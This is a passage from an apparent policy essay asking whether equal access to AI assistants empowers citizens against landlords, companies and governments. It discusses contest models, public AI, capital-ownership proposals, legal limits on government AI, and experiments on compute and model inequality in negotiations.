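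In a ratio contest, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its resources to its opponent's, raised to some power. The earlier court case between the tenant and the landlord was a ratio contest with a power of 1, so doubling both efforts left the tenant's chance at 20%. Doubling both efforts leaves the chances unchanged for any other power too, and *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains this for combat. The citizen in the table has about a 1% chance of winning both before and after AI. Two campaigns competing for a fixed amount of public attention are probably in something like a ratio contest.

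In a gap contest, where the odds depend on the difference between the two sides, the weaker side's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(k × gap)), and k measures how decisive an advantage is. With k at 0.02, the citizen's chance falls from 12% to about one in 400 million when the gap grows about tenfold. An auction for a building is an extreme case, because the highest bidder gets the whole building, however small the margin.

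Some conflicts have a threshold instead, and then equal multipliers can help the weaker side a great deal. Suppose the tenant's savings last six weeks and the hearing is in ten. If AI really multiplied those savings by ten, the tenant could hold out until the hearing, and it wouldn't matter that the landlord could now hold out for ten years. (AI would have to produce money to do this, and not just advice.)

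**A multiplier that grows with spending** is closer to Kulveit's argument. It assumes that the institution can keep getting better results by spending more on AI. With an exponent of 0.3, each unit of its resources becomes about four times as effective, while the citizen's single unit gains nothing. In a ratio contest, the citizen's chance falls from about 1% to 0.25%. Hirshleifer's formula gives the same odds without any AI if the power in it is 1.3, so AI here has the same effect as a rule change that makes size count for more. Litigation over vague legal standards, financial trading and lobbying may fit this case, because the other side can always answer a good move with a better one.

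The 0.3 is arbitrary, and even its sign is open to dispute. If AI helps people with few resources more than people with many, the exponent is negative, and at −0.3 the ratio would fall from 100 to about 25. So the sceptics need evidence that the returns to extra spending stay high, and the fact that rich institutions spend more doesn't provide it.

The optimists are right about contests in which skill has a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their budgets. Claiming a benefit under clear rules and citing an unambiguous clause of the housing code are similar. If both sides reach the ceiling in a ratio contest, the citizen's chance of winning rises from one in six to one in two. This assumes that a cheap assistant can reach the ceiling and that only skill affects the result. In a real eviction case, the tenant's savings matter as well as the wording of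 the lease.

The resources in Hirshleifer's formulas are those that each side *commits*, not everything it owns. In one of his examples, a party that values the prize at 100 gives up without a fight against a party that values it at 400. This favours citizens, because institutions handle many disputes and often don't care much about any one of them. A few determined residents can therefore sometimes beat a company with a hundred times their money. AI may weaken this protection by reducing the staff time each dispute takes. A company that used to ignore small disputes, or settle them to save that time, can now contest every one.

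### Government rests on opinion

The toy model takes a government's weapons as given. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. Since the many are stronger, he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards through their beliefs. Hume didn't think fear could be the original source of authority. One man can physically overpower only a few people, so people fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him.

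Hume also applied this to property. On his view, the landlord's title to four thousand flats is worth something only because the courts, the officers and most of the tenants accept it. He disagreed that property is the foundation of all government, noting that a government could last for ages while people who owned much of the wealth had no share in power. But if the constitution gave them even a small share, they could gradually expand it, as the House of Commons had done. By that reasoning, an AI company's wealth becomes politically dangerous mainly once the company has some role in government that it can expand.

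Hume also described something close to Hall's AI delegates. He thought the crown could influence British elections because it had to make the effort only once every seven years. If members of parliament had to follow their constituents' instructions, as Dutch deputies did, the crown would have to win people over for every vote, and no amount of skill or revenue could sustain that. AI delegates could give voters this kind of constant attention, but AI could also make constant influence affordable.

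In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished power, which comes from many people acting together, from violence, which depends on implements and can up to a point do without numbers. She argued that governments have always been so much better armed than their citizens that improvements in weapons hardly change the chances of a revolution. If so, it may not matter much whether the ratio in the toy model is 100 or 398. The government's advantage lasts only as long as soldiers obey. Once they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals, and Arendt observed that he won their support through concessions rather than commands.

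Ideas and organisation have moved armies many times, and assistants could in principle help people with both. Sceptics have several replies, some of them from Arendt. She thought violence could destroy power in a head-on clash, and she expected that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany. Power may also take a very long time to win. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Amor Mundi, 2013), the Arendt scholar Roger Berkowitz used Syria as an example of a government that had survived by violence but had irreparably damaged its power. The Syrian government lasted until December 2024, when much of its army stopped fighting and it fell in less than two weeks.

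Organisation can also favour the few. Arendt pointed out that slaves always outnumbered their masters, and that the masters ruled because they were better organised, not simply because they had better weapons. That fits Kulveit's worry. If AI helps a company's agents coordinate more than it helps a thousand tenants coordinate, the few may gain even in the kind of power that depends on acting together.

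The most important reply is that machines may let rulers do without workers and soldiers. Arendt thought that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change this, because one man with a button could then destroy anyone he pleased. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) connects this passage to AI and authoritarian governments. In the earlier essay, Berkowitz admitted that somebody still has to build, program and maintain the machines. But he thought that a programmer or an electrician could justify doing that job much more easily than a soldier could justify shooting protesters. The strength of this reply depends on how far rulers will really be able to do without workers and soldiers, which is a separate question.

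Patel gives two examples of what people might lose. The East German regime collapsed after border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it. Patel therefore wants AIs to have a robust moral sense of their own.

But his remedy also relies on opinion. He proposes laws and norms against governments using AI for mass surveillance, censorship and control, similar to the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after 1945. If Hume was right, such a norm restrains a ruler only through people whose obedience the ruler needs, so it would have to take hold while those people still have the jobs that let them refuse to obey.

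## The case that access helps only with ownership, law and public institutions

Some people accept much of the sceptics' case but don't think citizens must lose. They think personal AI assistants are worth having, but citizens also need a claim on productive assets or an institution that acts for them. A law can give a tenant the right to a repair, and shares can give the tenant part of a company's income. The tenant doesn't have to win an argument with a landlord every month to keep these rights, though somebody still has to enforce them.

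In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, the media researcher Petter Bae Brandtzaeg (2026) objects that equal access to an assistant doesn't give people equal power, because the companies that own the infrastructure still decide which models exist, what they cost and how they behave. Personalisation can therefore create an "illusion of decentralization".

He also worries that assistants weaken people's ties with one another. People have long relied on acquaintances, neighbours and colleagues for advice and small favours, and a chatbot can now supply much of this at any hour, with no need to return the favour. Brandtzaeg calls the shift "AI individualism". Rent strikes start from conversations such as one tenant asking another about a rent letter and finding out that both got it. A tenant who asks an assistant instead probably gets a better answer but may never hear that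 the neighbour got the same letter.

The evidence for this is thin so far. Brandtzaeg cites research that links heavier chatbot use to loneliness and less socialising, but lonely people may use chatbots more, and the research isn't about tenants' unions. In the Californian village test, personal agents introduced strangers to each other. An assistant could also tell a tenant that eleven neighbours had asked about the same letter, if the neighbours had agreed to share this and the provider had built the feature.

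### A state on the citizens' side

Kulveit wants something like a state that is committed to empowering its citizens. In his illustrative split of the world's agency, described earlier, individuals' share falls from 60% to 43%. If the state acts for citizens, their combined share falls only from 80% to 71%. If the state sides with the companies, those two together hold 57% against the citizens' 43%. In this example, the state's allegiance matters more than whether individuals' AI improves as fast as everyone else's.

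Kulveit calls this his best guess and doesn't explain how to keep such a state loyal. He also thinks nearly all purely economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, a state could give them what they asked for and still serve them badly. Other writers have worked out specific measures a state on the citizens' side might take.

### Public AI and public computing power

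Anyone can download an open-weight model, but someone has to pay for the chips and engineers to run it, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025). They compare such models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so vast that readers have to hire a private guide. They want public money to cover running and updating models as well as training them, and publicly accountable bodies, such as universities and utilities, to host them.

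The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares public AI to a public option in health care, where a government insurer would compete with private ones. AI companies would stay in business but would have to match the public service on price, quality and ethics. If a company tripled its price or refused to help with a rent strike, a tenant could switch to the public service.

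The tenant could switch only if the public model were good enough. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in September 2025, as the most advanced public model. Its computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates, and about 20 researchers did substantial work on it over six months. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored over 92%, and commercial models have improved a lot since then. Sanders and Schneier find that Apertus performs closer to the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model might help a tenant cite a clear clause of the housing code, but it would compete poorly with a landlord's best AI in a case where a cleverer argument always helps.

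Public developers can also end up depending on the companies they are supposed to compete with. Singapore trained its early SEA-LION models from scratch, but recent versions mostly adapt open-weight models from Google and Alibaba.

Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that citizens are in charge. The Apertus team wrote the charter that guides the model's answers and checked it with a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with its principles. The team has deliberately kept political institutions out of its decisions. This protects the model from a minister who wants flattering answers, but it also means voters can't steer the model as they might a public water company.

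*Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) starts with the hardware because a few companies own most of it. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, proposes applying tools that American regulators have long used on telephone and cable networks. Common-carrier rules would make cloud companies serve all customers on fair terms. Companies that build data centres would have to set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, as cable companies once had to set aside channels for public use. They would also have to disclose how much capacity they control, what they charge and how much they keep for themselves.

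Common-carrier rules would stop a cloud company from cutting off a tenants' union to please a big landlord. But the landlord could still buy a thousand times as much computing power as the union at the same price. A reserved supply would do more to reduce that gap. However, the public supplies Goodman mentions, the federal National AI Research Resource and New York's Empire AI, are mostly for researchers.

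Schneier and Sanders (2026) go much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If investors decide that the two companies can't make money, they want the government to take them over, run their research as national laboratories and manage their computing like a water or power utility. This would end the companies' private control of their models, but it would also put some of the best models under the government that commands the police and the army. Anyone who fears the state more than the companies would want strict legal limits first.

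### Shares in capital

Chips and robots also earn income for their owners, and eventually that could be most of all income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which physical capital and thinking are each of little use without the other. If some essential tasks still need human thought, people remain scarce and wages keep a substantial share of income. If AI can do every essential task, software spreads to all the available hardware, which becomes the bottleneck. Physical capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares of labour and AI software fall towards zero. A tax on AI use might work well at first, but it would eventually raise little relative to the size of the economy. A lasting policy would have to draw on income from chips, robots and other machines.

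A government can tax income from capital or spread ownership of the capital, and in principle both can pay people the same amount. Suppose capital earns an average of $100,000 a year per person, but one owner receives $1 million and most people receive nothing. A 30% tax, paid out equally, gives everyone $30,000 and leaves the owner with $730,000. If the government instead takes 30% of all capital and gives everyone an equal share of it, incomes are the same, but the two policies differ in who can stop the payments.

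*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. The paper uses "AGI" to mean AI that could take many people's jobs, including physical jobs, which robots would do.

| Scheme | Who controls the asset | Who can take the benefit back |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | The owners, by giving less |
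| Universal basic income (cash) or services (such as free housing and food) | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates | The government, by cutting the benefit, or owners, by moving abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | The government, by keeping the dividends or selling the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | A government that confiscates shares or rewrites company law |
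| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also shut down or even destroy equipment | Anyone who can seize the equipment or disable the switches |

The ranking isn't strict. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders would. Citizens might also sell their own shares, so Growiec and colleagues think basic capital must be non-transferable to keep reducing inequality. That seems right, but a citizen who can't sell a share has less control over it than the landlord has over the flats.

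A simpler policy would pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want. One of Trammell and Ho's replies is that widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. Each buyer gets only a small part of that benefit, so people might buy too few shares.

In the United States, politicians and companies have mostly talked about a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026).

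Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier oppose relying on such a fund. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with a large stake in AI companies would want their profits to grow, and might weaken regulation or suppress competition to help them. They think Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy in this way. They would rather tax the companies and build public AI separately. But a tax also gives the government a reason to want profitable companies, so the two approaches probably differ only in degree.

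Another difficulty is that a fund's payments could be small compared with wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, as Prospect points out, which is about $35,000 per American. If the AI companies were together worth $4 trillion and paid out 4% of that each year, a 5% stake would bring in about $24 a year per American, and a 50% stake about $235. A fund could replace wages only if the companies came to earn a large part of national income, which is the situation its supporters worry about.

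*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a proposal similar to the kill switch. They warn that a government that shares wealth can later withhold it, and suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. If a million people refused to lease their portions, that hardware would stand idle, as a factory does during a strike.

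This answers the sceptics more directly than any AI assistant could, because it gives citizens some control over infrastructure. But the chips would still be in someone else's building. The operator could install new chips that have no locks, and police could force people to hand over their keys. People who lived on the lease income would lose it for as long as they withheld their keys. Switches that can destroy equipment are riskier still, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge "immense risks" in adding them to critical infrastructure.

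### Legal limits on government AI

Owning shares wouldn't protect citizens from a government that used its own AI against them. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, concentrates on military force, intelligence, surveillance and criminal punishment. Existing checks in these areas are weak. Much of the work is secret, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to examine it. Contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies can't monitor what officials do with their models. People can also refuse orders, as South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024, but that check disappears if machines take over their jobs.

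Suppose a president orders armed drones against a rent strike. Forethought's proposals would put several obstacles in the way:

- **Limits on command.** A law could cap how much autonomous force one person controls, require several people to authorise its use and prevent the drones from operating in certain places.
- **Law-following AI.** Developers would train government systems to follow the law and not just instructions, so the AI planning the operation should refuse an illegal order.
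- **Records.** The system would log the order as a federal record, and software would flag it to a court or congressional committee.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress, and government auditors would have the capacity to investigate.

Only a Defense Department directive currently governs American autonomous weapons, and officials could rescind it at any time. Forethought suggests putting rules into the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those anyway. It also wants AI researchers to organise, agree on uses they won't support and boycott employers who pursue those uses. It models this on the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945 and which supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

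Law-following AI could in principle refuse illegal orders, as a human official might. It would still be obedient AI if it answers to the state acting through its laws, rather than to the individual official giving it instructions. But a president with a compliant legislature could make the order legal first, and somebody has to decide what the AI should do when the law is unclear. Forethought also worries that strict rules could slow a democracy's adoption of AI while its rivals press ahead, and it isn't sure that outside monitoring will make much difference, especially in classified work.

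### The problem of circularity

The proposals all depend on a government that keeps its word. But institutions may protect people only while people can make trouble for those in charge, for example by striking or voting them out. If so, the proposals depend on the same power they are meant to secure. If AI takes that power away, the basic income, the shares and the drone law will fail just when citizens have nothing else to rely on.

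Supporters of these policies take the problem seriously. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, concedes that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Saffron Huang and Sam Manning warn in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time redistribution becomes necessary, AI owners may be too powerful to tax and citizens may no longer have the leverage to demand a share.

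A benefit can also shrink relative to capital income without anyone abolishing it. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own incomes. If capital income grew by 10% a year and the payment by 3%, the ratio of the payment to capital income would fall by about 73% over twenty years.

Trammell and Ho don't think the loss of leverage makes collapse inevitable. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly. Wealthy taxpayers also have reasons to keep one another honest, because each helps fund the legal system that punishes the others, expecting to be punished for cheating. But elderly people vote, and most workers expect to grow old but not to become AI investors. Trammell and Ho also note that the same reasoning would let people rely on rich owners' charity, which nobody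 they know of proposes.

The more common reply is to act early. Huang and Manning call this predistribution: giving people capital, skills and access to computing power before inequality becomes entrenched. The GI Bill of 1944 helped American veterans get an education, buy homes and start businesses. Norway asserted its rights over North Sea oil early, and now taxes the industry at 78% and saves the money in a public fund.

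These are good precedents for acting early, but in neither case did the beneficiaries later become economically unnecessary. The veterans became workers and taxpayers, and Norway's government still depends on its workers and taxpayers. So early action solves the circularity only if citizens get something that keeps giving them leverage, which a promise of cash doesn't. Voting shares might if courts enforce the votes, and keys to computing power might even if the courts are slow.

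Drago and Laine also want to keep people needed for longer, by building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They admit this can't last forever, but they reject the idea that only permanent solutions are worth considering. A few more years would give people time to get laws passed and acquire assets while they can still strike or vote a government out, and personal AI assistants could help with the drafting and organising.

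## Unequal models and unequal computing power

Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers would make a court fairer only if both sides had roughly equal AI, and they may not. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an AI agent at all, having a good one and having many.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord both use AI in a legal dispute. The landlord can gain an advantage by renting a better model, which the tenant can't afford or isn't allowed to use. If they use the same model, the landlord can buy more inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model, and have the model check and redraft an argument forty times. The landlord can also run more agents and give them better material, such as the records of four thousand tenancies and every ruling by the local judge.

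Sharp and colleagues point out that adding near-identical agents can bring rapidly diminishing returns because their work overlaps, while a varied team may keep improving as it grows. They expect agents' intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, because an agent without access to databases and payment systems can only give advice.

### What extra computing power buys

The most useful measurements come from *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers gave AI agents hacking exercises and varied how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each attempt could use. They estimated the longest exercises, in hours of a skilled human's time, that agents could complete 80% of the time. For the best models in the study, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about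 2 hours to about 14.

Using twenty times as many tokens increased the length of the hacking exercises sevenfold, an exponent of about 0.65. The toy multiplier model used 0.3, although the length of a hacking exercise isn't the same as power over anyone.

Extra computing power affects other tasks very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on software, mathematics, medical and general academic questions with token budgets far above the usual ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores in advanced mathematics by about 12 percentage points, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on only 12 problems. Nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points on one set of software tasks. On medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

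AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack. A tenant's agent can check that a clause exists, but it can't find out whether a judge will accept its argument until the judge rules. I'd guess extra computing power helps less in litigation than in hacking but more than in medical advice, though none of these benchmarks tests litigation.

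Extra computing power also helps more when the user has data for checking a model's answers. On the academic questions, extra tokens added about 15 points when researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and about 8 when they didn't. A landlord with hundreds of past cases can get this kind of feedback by testing new arguments against old rulings, which a tenant with one case can't do.

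People who can pay for human experts still have a further advantage. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, assumes that on most tasks today, agents' scores level off sooner than humans' do as spending rises. If so, beyond a certain level of spending, another thousand dollars is better spent on a lawyer than on AI, and the landlord is more likely to reach that level.

### A $20 subscription against a company's budget

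The dollar gap between a citizen and a company depends enormously on the company. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* uses payment records from more than 70,000 American businesses. Each month, the top 1% of firms by AI spending per employee spend $7,449 per employee, the top 10% spend $611, and the median firm spends $11.38.

Suppose the landlord has 50 office staff and 20 serious disputes a month, and spends its whole AI budget on the disputes. The tenant has one dispute and $20. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release in June 2026, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. If nine tokens in ten are input, a million tokens cost $14.

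| Who is spending | Monthly AI budget | Per dispute | Tokens per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | $20 | $20 | 1.4 million |
| Landlord that spends like the median firm | $569 | $28 | 2 million |
| Landlord that spends like the top 10% | $30,550 | $1,528 | 109 million |
| Landlord that spends like the top 1% | $372,450 | $18,623 | 1.3 billion |

The tenant is roughly level with a typical firm and can afford almost ninety medical-type questions, each costing about 22 cents before extra tokens stop helping. But one 50-million-token attempt costs $700, or nearly three years of the tenant's subscription. A landlord in the top 10% could pay for two such attempts per dispute.

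These figures probably exaggerate the gap. No landlord spends its entire AI budget on disputes, and a subscription may include more tokens than the same money would buy at list prices. Ramp's customers also aren't a random sample of companies, but a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found a similar skew. More than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in all of 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

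Companies ration AI too. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber capped each employee's use at $1,500 a month after costs grew out of control across the industry. At one business, a single employee spent over $150,000 in a month. In late November, Ramp found that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that firms pay for. The landlord with fifty agents working on one case is therefore still mostly hypothetical, though there is money to pay for it.

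### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents on real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. For one week, the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

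Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met to swap the goods.

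In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both of these markets, once through each model, and Opus's price was $3.64 higher on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for a given item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 between two Opus agents, although these averages probably cover different items.

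The employees mostly didn't notice. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that could easily be chance, but some of them may have sensed a difference. Losing $2.45 on a $20 purchase is hard to notice, and outside an experiment nobody sees what a better agent would have paid.

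Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to whether items sold or for how much, which suggests that good instructions may not make up for a cheap model.

The trial was small and lasted a week. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they traded cheap things with colleagues. None of them faced a business that makes the same kind of deal every day. The unequal deals also never cost anyone money, because the agents were equal in the only market whose deals counted. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if people believe the more expensive one is worth its price.

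### Other negotiations between unequal agents

Larger experiments support the basic finding but suggest that weak models hurt sellers more than buyers. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one, while sellers with weak models earned 7% to 14% less. Tenants and shoppers would therefore lose less from a cheap agent than job seekers, who are selling their labour. Even so, 2% of a $1,500 rent is $30 a month, more than the subscription costs. The smallest model tested also exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for the strong model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's cheap ones are much better.

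A better model doesn't always get a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts. Alibaba's best model did very well on general ability but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. Each side's patience explained 90% of the variation in how the gains were split, and a user can set an agent's patience for free by changing its instructions.

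This may not let a real tenant bargain as though they had years of savings, because the experiment told each agent how patient the other was. A real landlord's agent has no reason to believe what a tenant's agent tells it. Being in more of a hurry than the other side also reduced stronger agents' advantage in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), though the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

Poor strategy may even help some weak parties. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers largely determined the final deal, regardless of what each side valued. In *LLM Rationalis?*, agents for sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. An agent that overlooks its user's weakness might get that user a better deal than a more realistic agent would, at least until the other side's agent learns to challenge such offers.

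*SCARCE* (2026) looks at money instead of skill. Its agents bid against one another during long coding projects, with one agent given a larger budget than the rest. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rich agent won 84% of the contested rounds at full budget and 53% even when it had spent most of its money. With GLM-5.3, the rich agent overbid early and then ran out of money. Everyone's bids rose over time when budgets were unequal and fell when they were equal. A poorer bidder in such a market loses more often and pays more when it wins.

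### Who designs the consumer's agent, and what happens when everyone has one

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A letting website's own agent would be free, easy to use and able to see data that outsiders can't, but it might steer a tenant towards flats that earn the website more. The tenant's own agent is more likely to act in the tenant's interest, but the website can slow it down or block it.

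The paper is fairly hopeful about consumers. Many firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract, and agents would make fewer such mistakes. People buy a home perhaps once a decade, from professionals who sell homes every day, but an agent could draw on the experience of millions of transactions. Agents don't get bored, so they could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead.

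Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if more computing power keeps improving results, agents may cost more when more is at stake, much as lawyers do. The landlord would then outspend the tenant mainly in cases that affect all four thousand flats. Under Meta's proposed compute auction, heavy demand from companies could also raise the tenant's price. If the gains from computing power level off, as Shahidi and colleagues expect at some point, good agents could be free with advertising or included with a phone.

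Congestion is a problem even if everyone's agent is equally good. When job applications take no effort, employers learn less from each one and receive more than they can read, so each applicant's extra applications make things worse for the others. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for posts or messages, and Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for reading pages. But if a fee of $1 per message stops a company from sending a million enquiries, a tenant who has to contact 200 landlords would also pay $200.

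*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies for unequal agents: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would work in a market with many sellers, but they wouldn't help a tenant who already has a landlord unless the law required the landlord to use a weaker agent. The paper also points out that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users, and that an independent agent could take some of it away.

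### Strong models that the public couldn't use

In 2026, money wasn't the only barrier to the best models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in early April but gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered this class of model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses. The partners, which included Apple and NVIDIA according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, were supposed to use it to fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

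The public waited about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with safeguards. Questions on some topics, including cybersecurity, went to an older model instead, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and at first only vetted defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that there was no clear timeline for admitting more vetted users, and that OpenAI also reserved unrestricted use of its cyber models for vetted researchers, governments and companies.

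A two-month wait hardly matters for the tenant's letter, but it matters much more for Zuckerberg's argument that universal hacking skill would make everyone safer, because the developers chose to give that skill to large organisations first. They had a good reason, since Mythos took 31 minutes in testing to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, and millions of ordinary people benefit if Apple can repair its phones before criminals have the same tool. But a small charity with its own server had to wait, and so did an activist who wanted to know whether a government was spying on her phone. Access can also end after release. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* mentions that Fable 5 was later suspended because of security concerns.

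### Whether cheap models catch up

The optimists can reply that today's expensive abilities will soon be cheap. Epoch AI, a research group, argues against the view that the cost of running models will be a lasting burden, because the price of reaching any *given* level of ability falls rapidly. At an illustrative rate of two-thirds a year, the result that now costs $700 would cost $26 in three years. Part of the saving comes from models that need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found this on four of six benchmarks, counting only tasks the models could solve. Businesses are also starting to choose cheaper models, including DeepSeek's, according to Ramp, which suggests that the best model isn't worth its price for much ordinary work.

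But by then the landlord will have a newer model too. In AISI's hacking exercises, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. When the budget rose twentyfold, the length of task a somewhat weaker model could complete rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the best model's rose from 2 hours to 14. Switching to the best model therefore tripled the task length for a user with a small budget, but the gap between small and large budgets grew from just over 3 hours to 12. The ratio rose only from 6 to 7, so a contest that depends on the ratio would have changed much less than one that depends on the gap. Over the past year, the trend in task length was also about 60% steeper at the large budget than at the small one.

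Cheap models can fully match expensive ones only on tasks where performance has an upper limit. Avoiding terrible deals seems to be one such task. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts 19% of the time, the middle tier 0.6% and the best tier never. Finding a deal that maximizes the two sides' combined gains may be another, since one of Google's cheaper models captured 98.7% of the possible gains and OpenAI's best captured 98.2%. Dividing those gains has no such limit, because any extra dollar for the landlord comes from the tenant.

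When more computing power stops improving results, a better model may still improve them. On the medical questions, more tokens barely helped any model, but newer models answered somewhat better. For such questions, a citizen needs a recent model more than a lot of computing power, and a recent model is much easier to provide to everyone. On the hacking tasks, most models showed neither a levelling-off nor a ceiling on performance, even at 50 million tokens.

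None of this evidence measures what happens when one side of a real dispute can spend far more on AI than the other. AISI varied the budget but gave the agents no opponent, and the negotiation experiments mostly varied the model. A better test would take several hundred evenly balanced rent disputes, give the tenant's side a $20 assistant, and let the landlord's side spend $20, $200, $2,000 or $20,000. Retired housing judges who didn't know the budgets would decide each case. Zuckerberg would be mostly right about lawyers if the tenants' success rate fell from 50% to 45% and stayed there, but Kulveit would be if it kept falling with every tenfold increase in the landlord's spending. Repeating the test each year with the same budgets would show whether cheap models were closing the gap.

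## Turning AI help into income and businesses

A tenant who can't outspend the landlord on AI might still use a cheap assistant to earn more. The extra money would pay for lawyers, better models and more months of holding out, so it would do a lot to answer the sceptics. If the tenant is a freelance logo designer, the assistant has to make the work better or quicker, customers have to pay for it, and a lender may have to finance any expansion. Rivals, suppliers and the landlord also have to leave the tenant with some of the profit. If any of these steps fails, the tenant can become a much better designer without becoming richer.

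### Choosing among the advice

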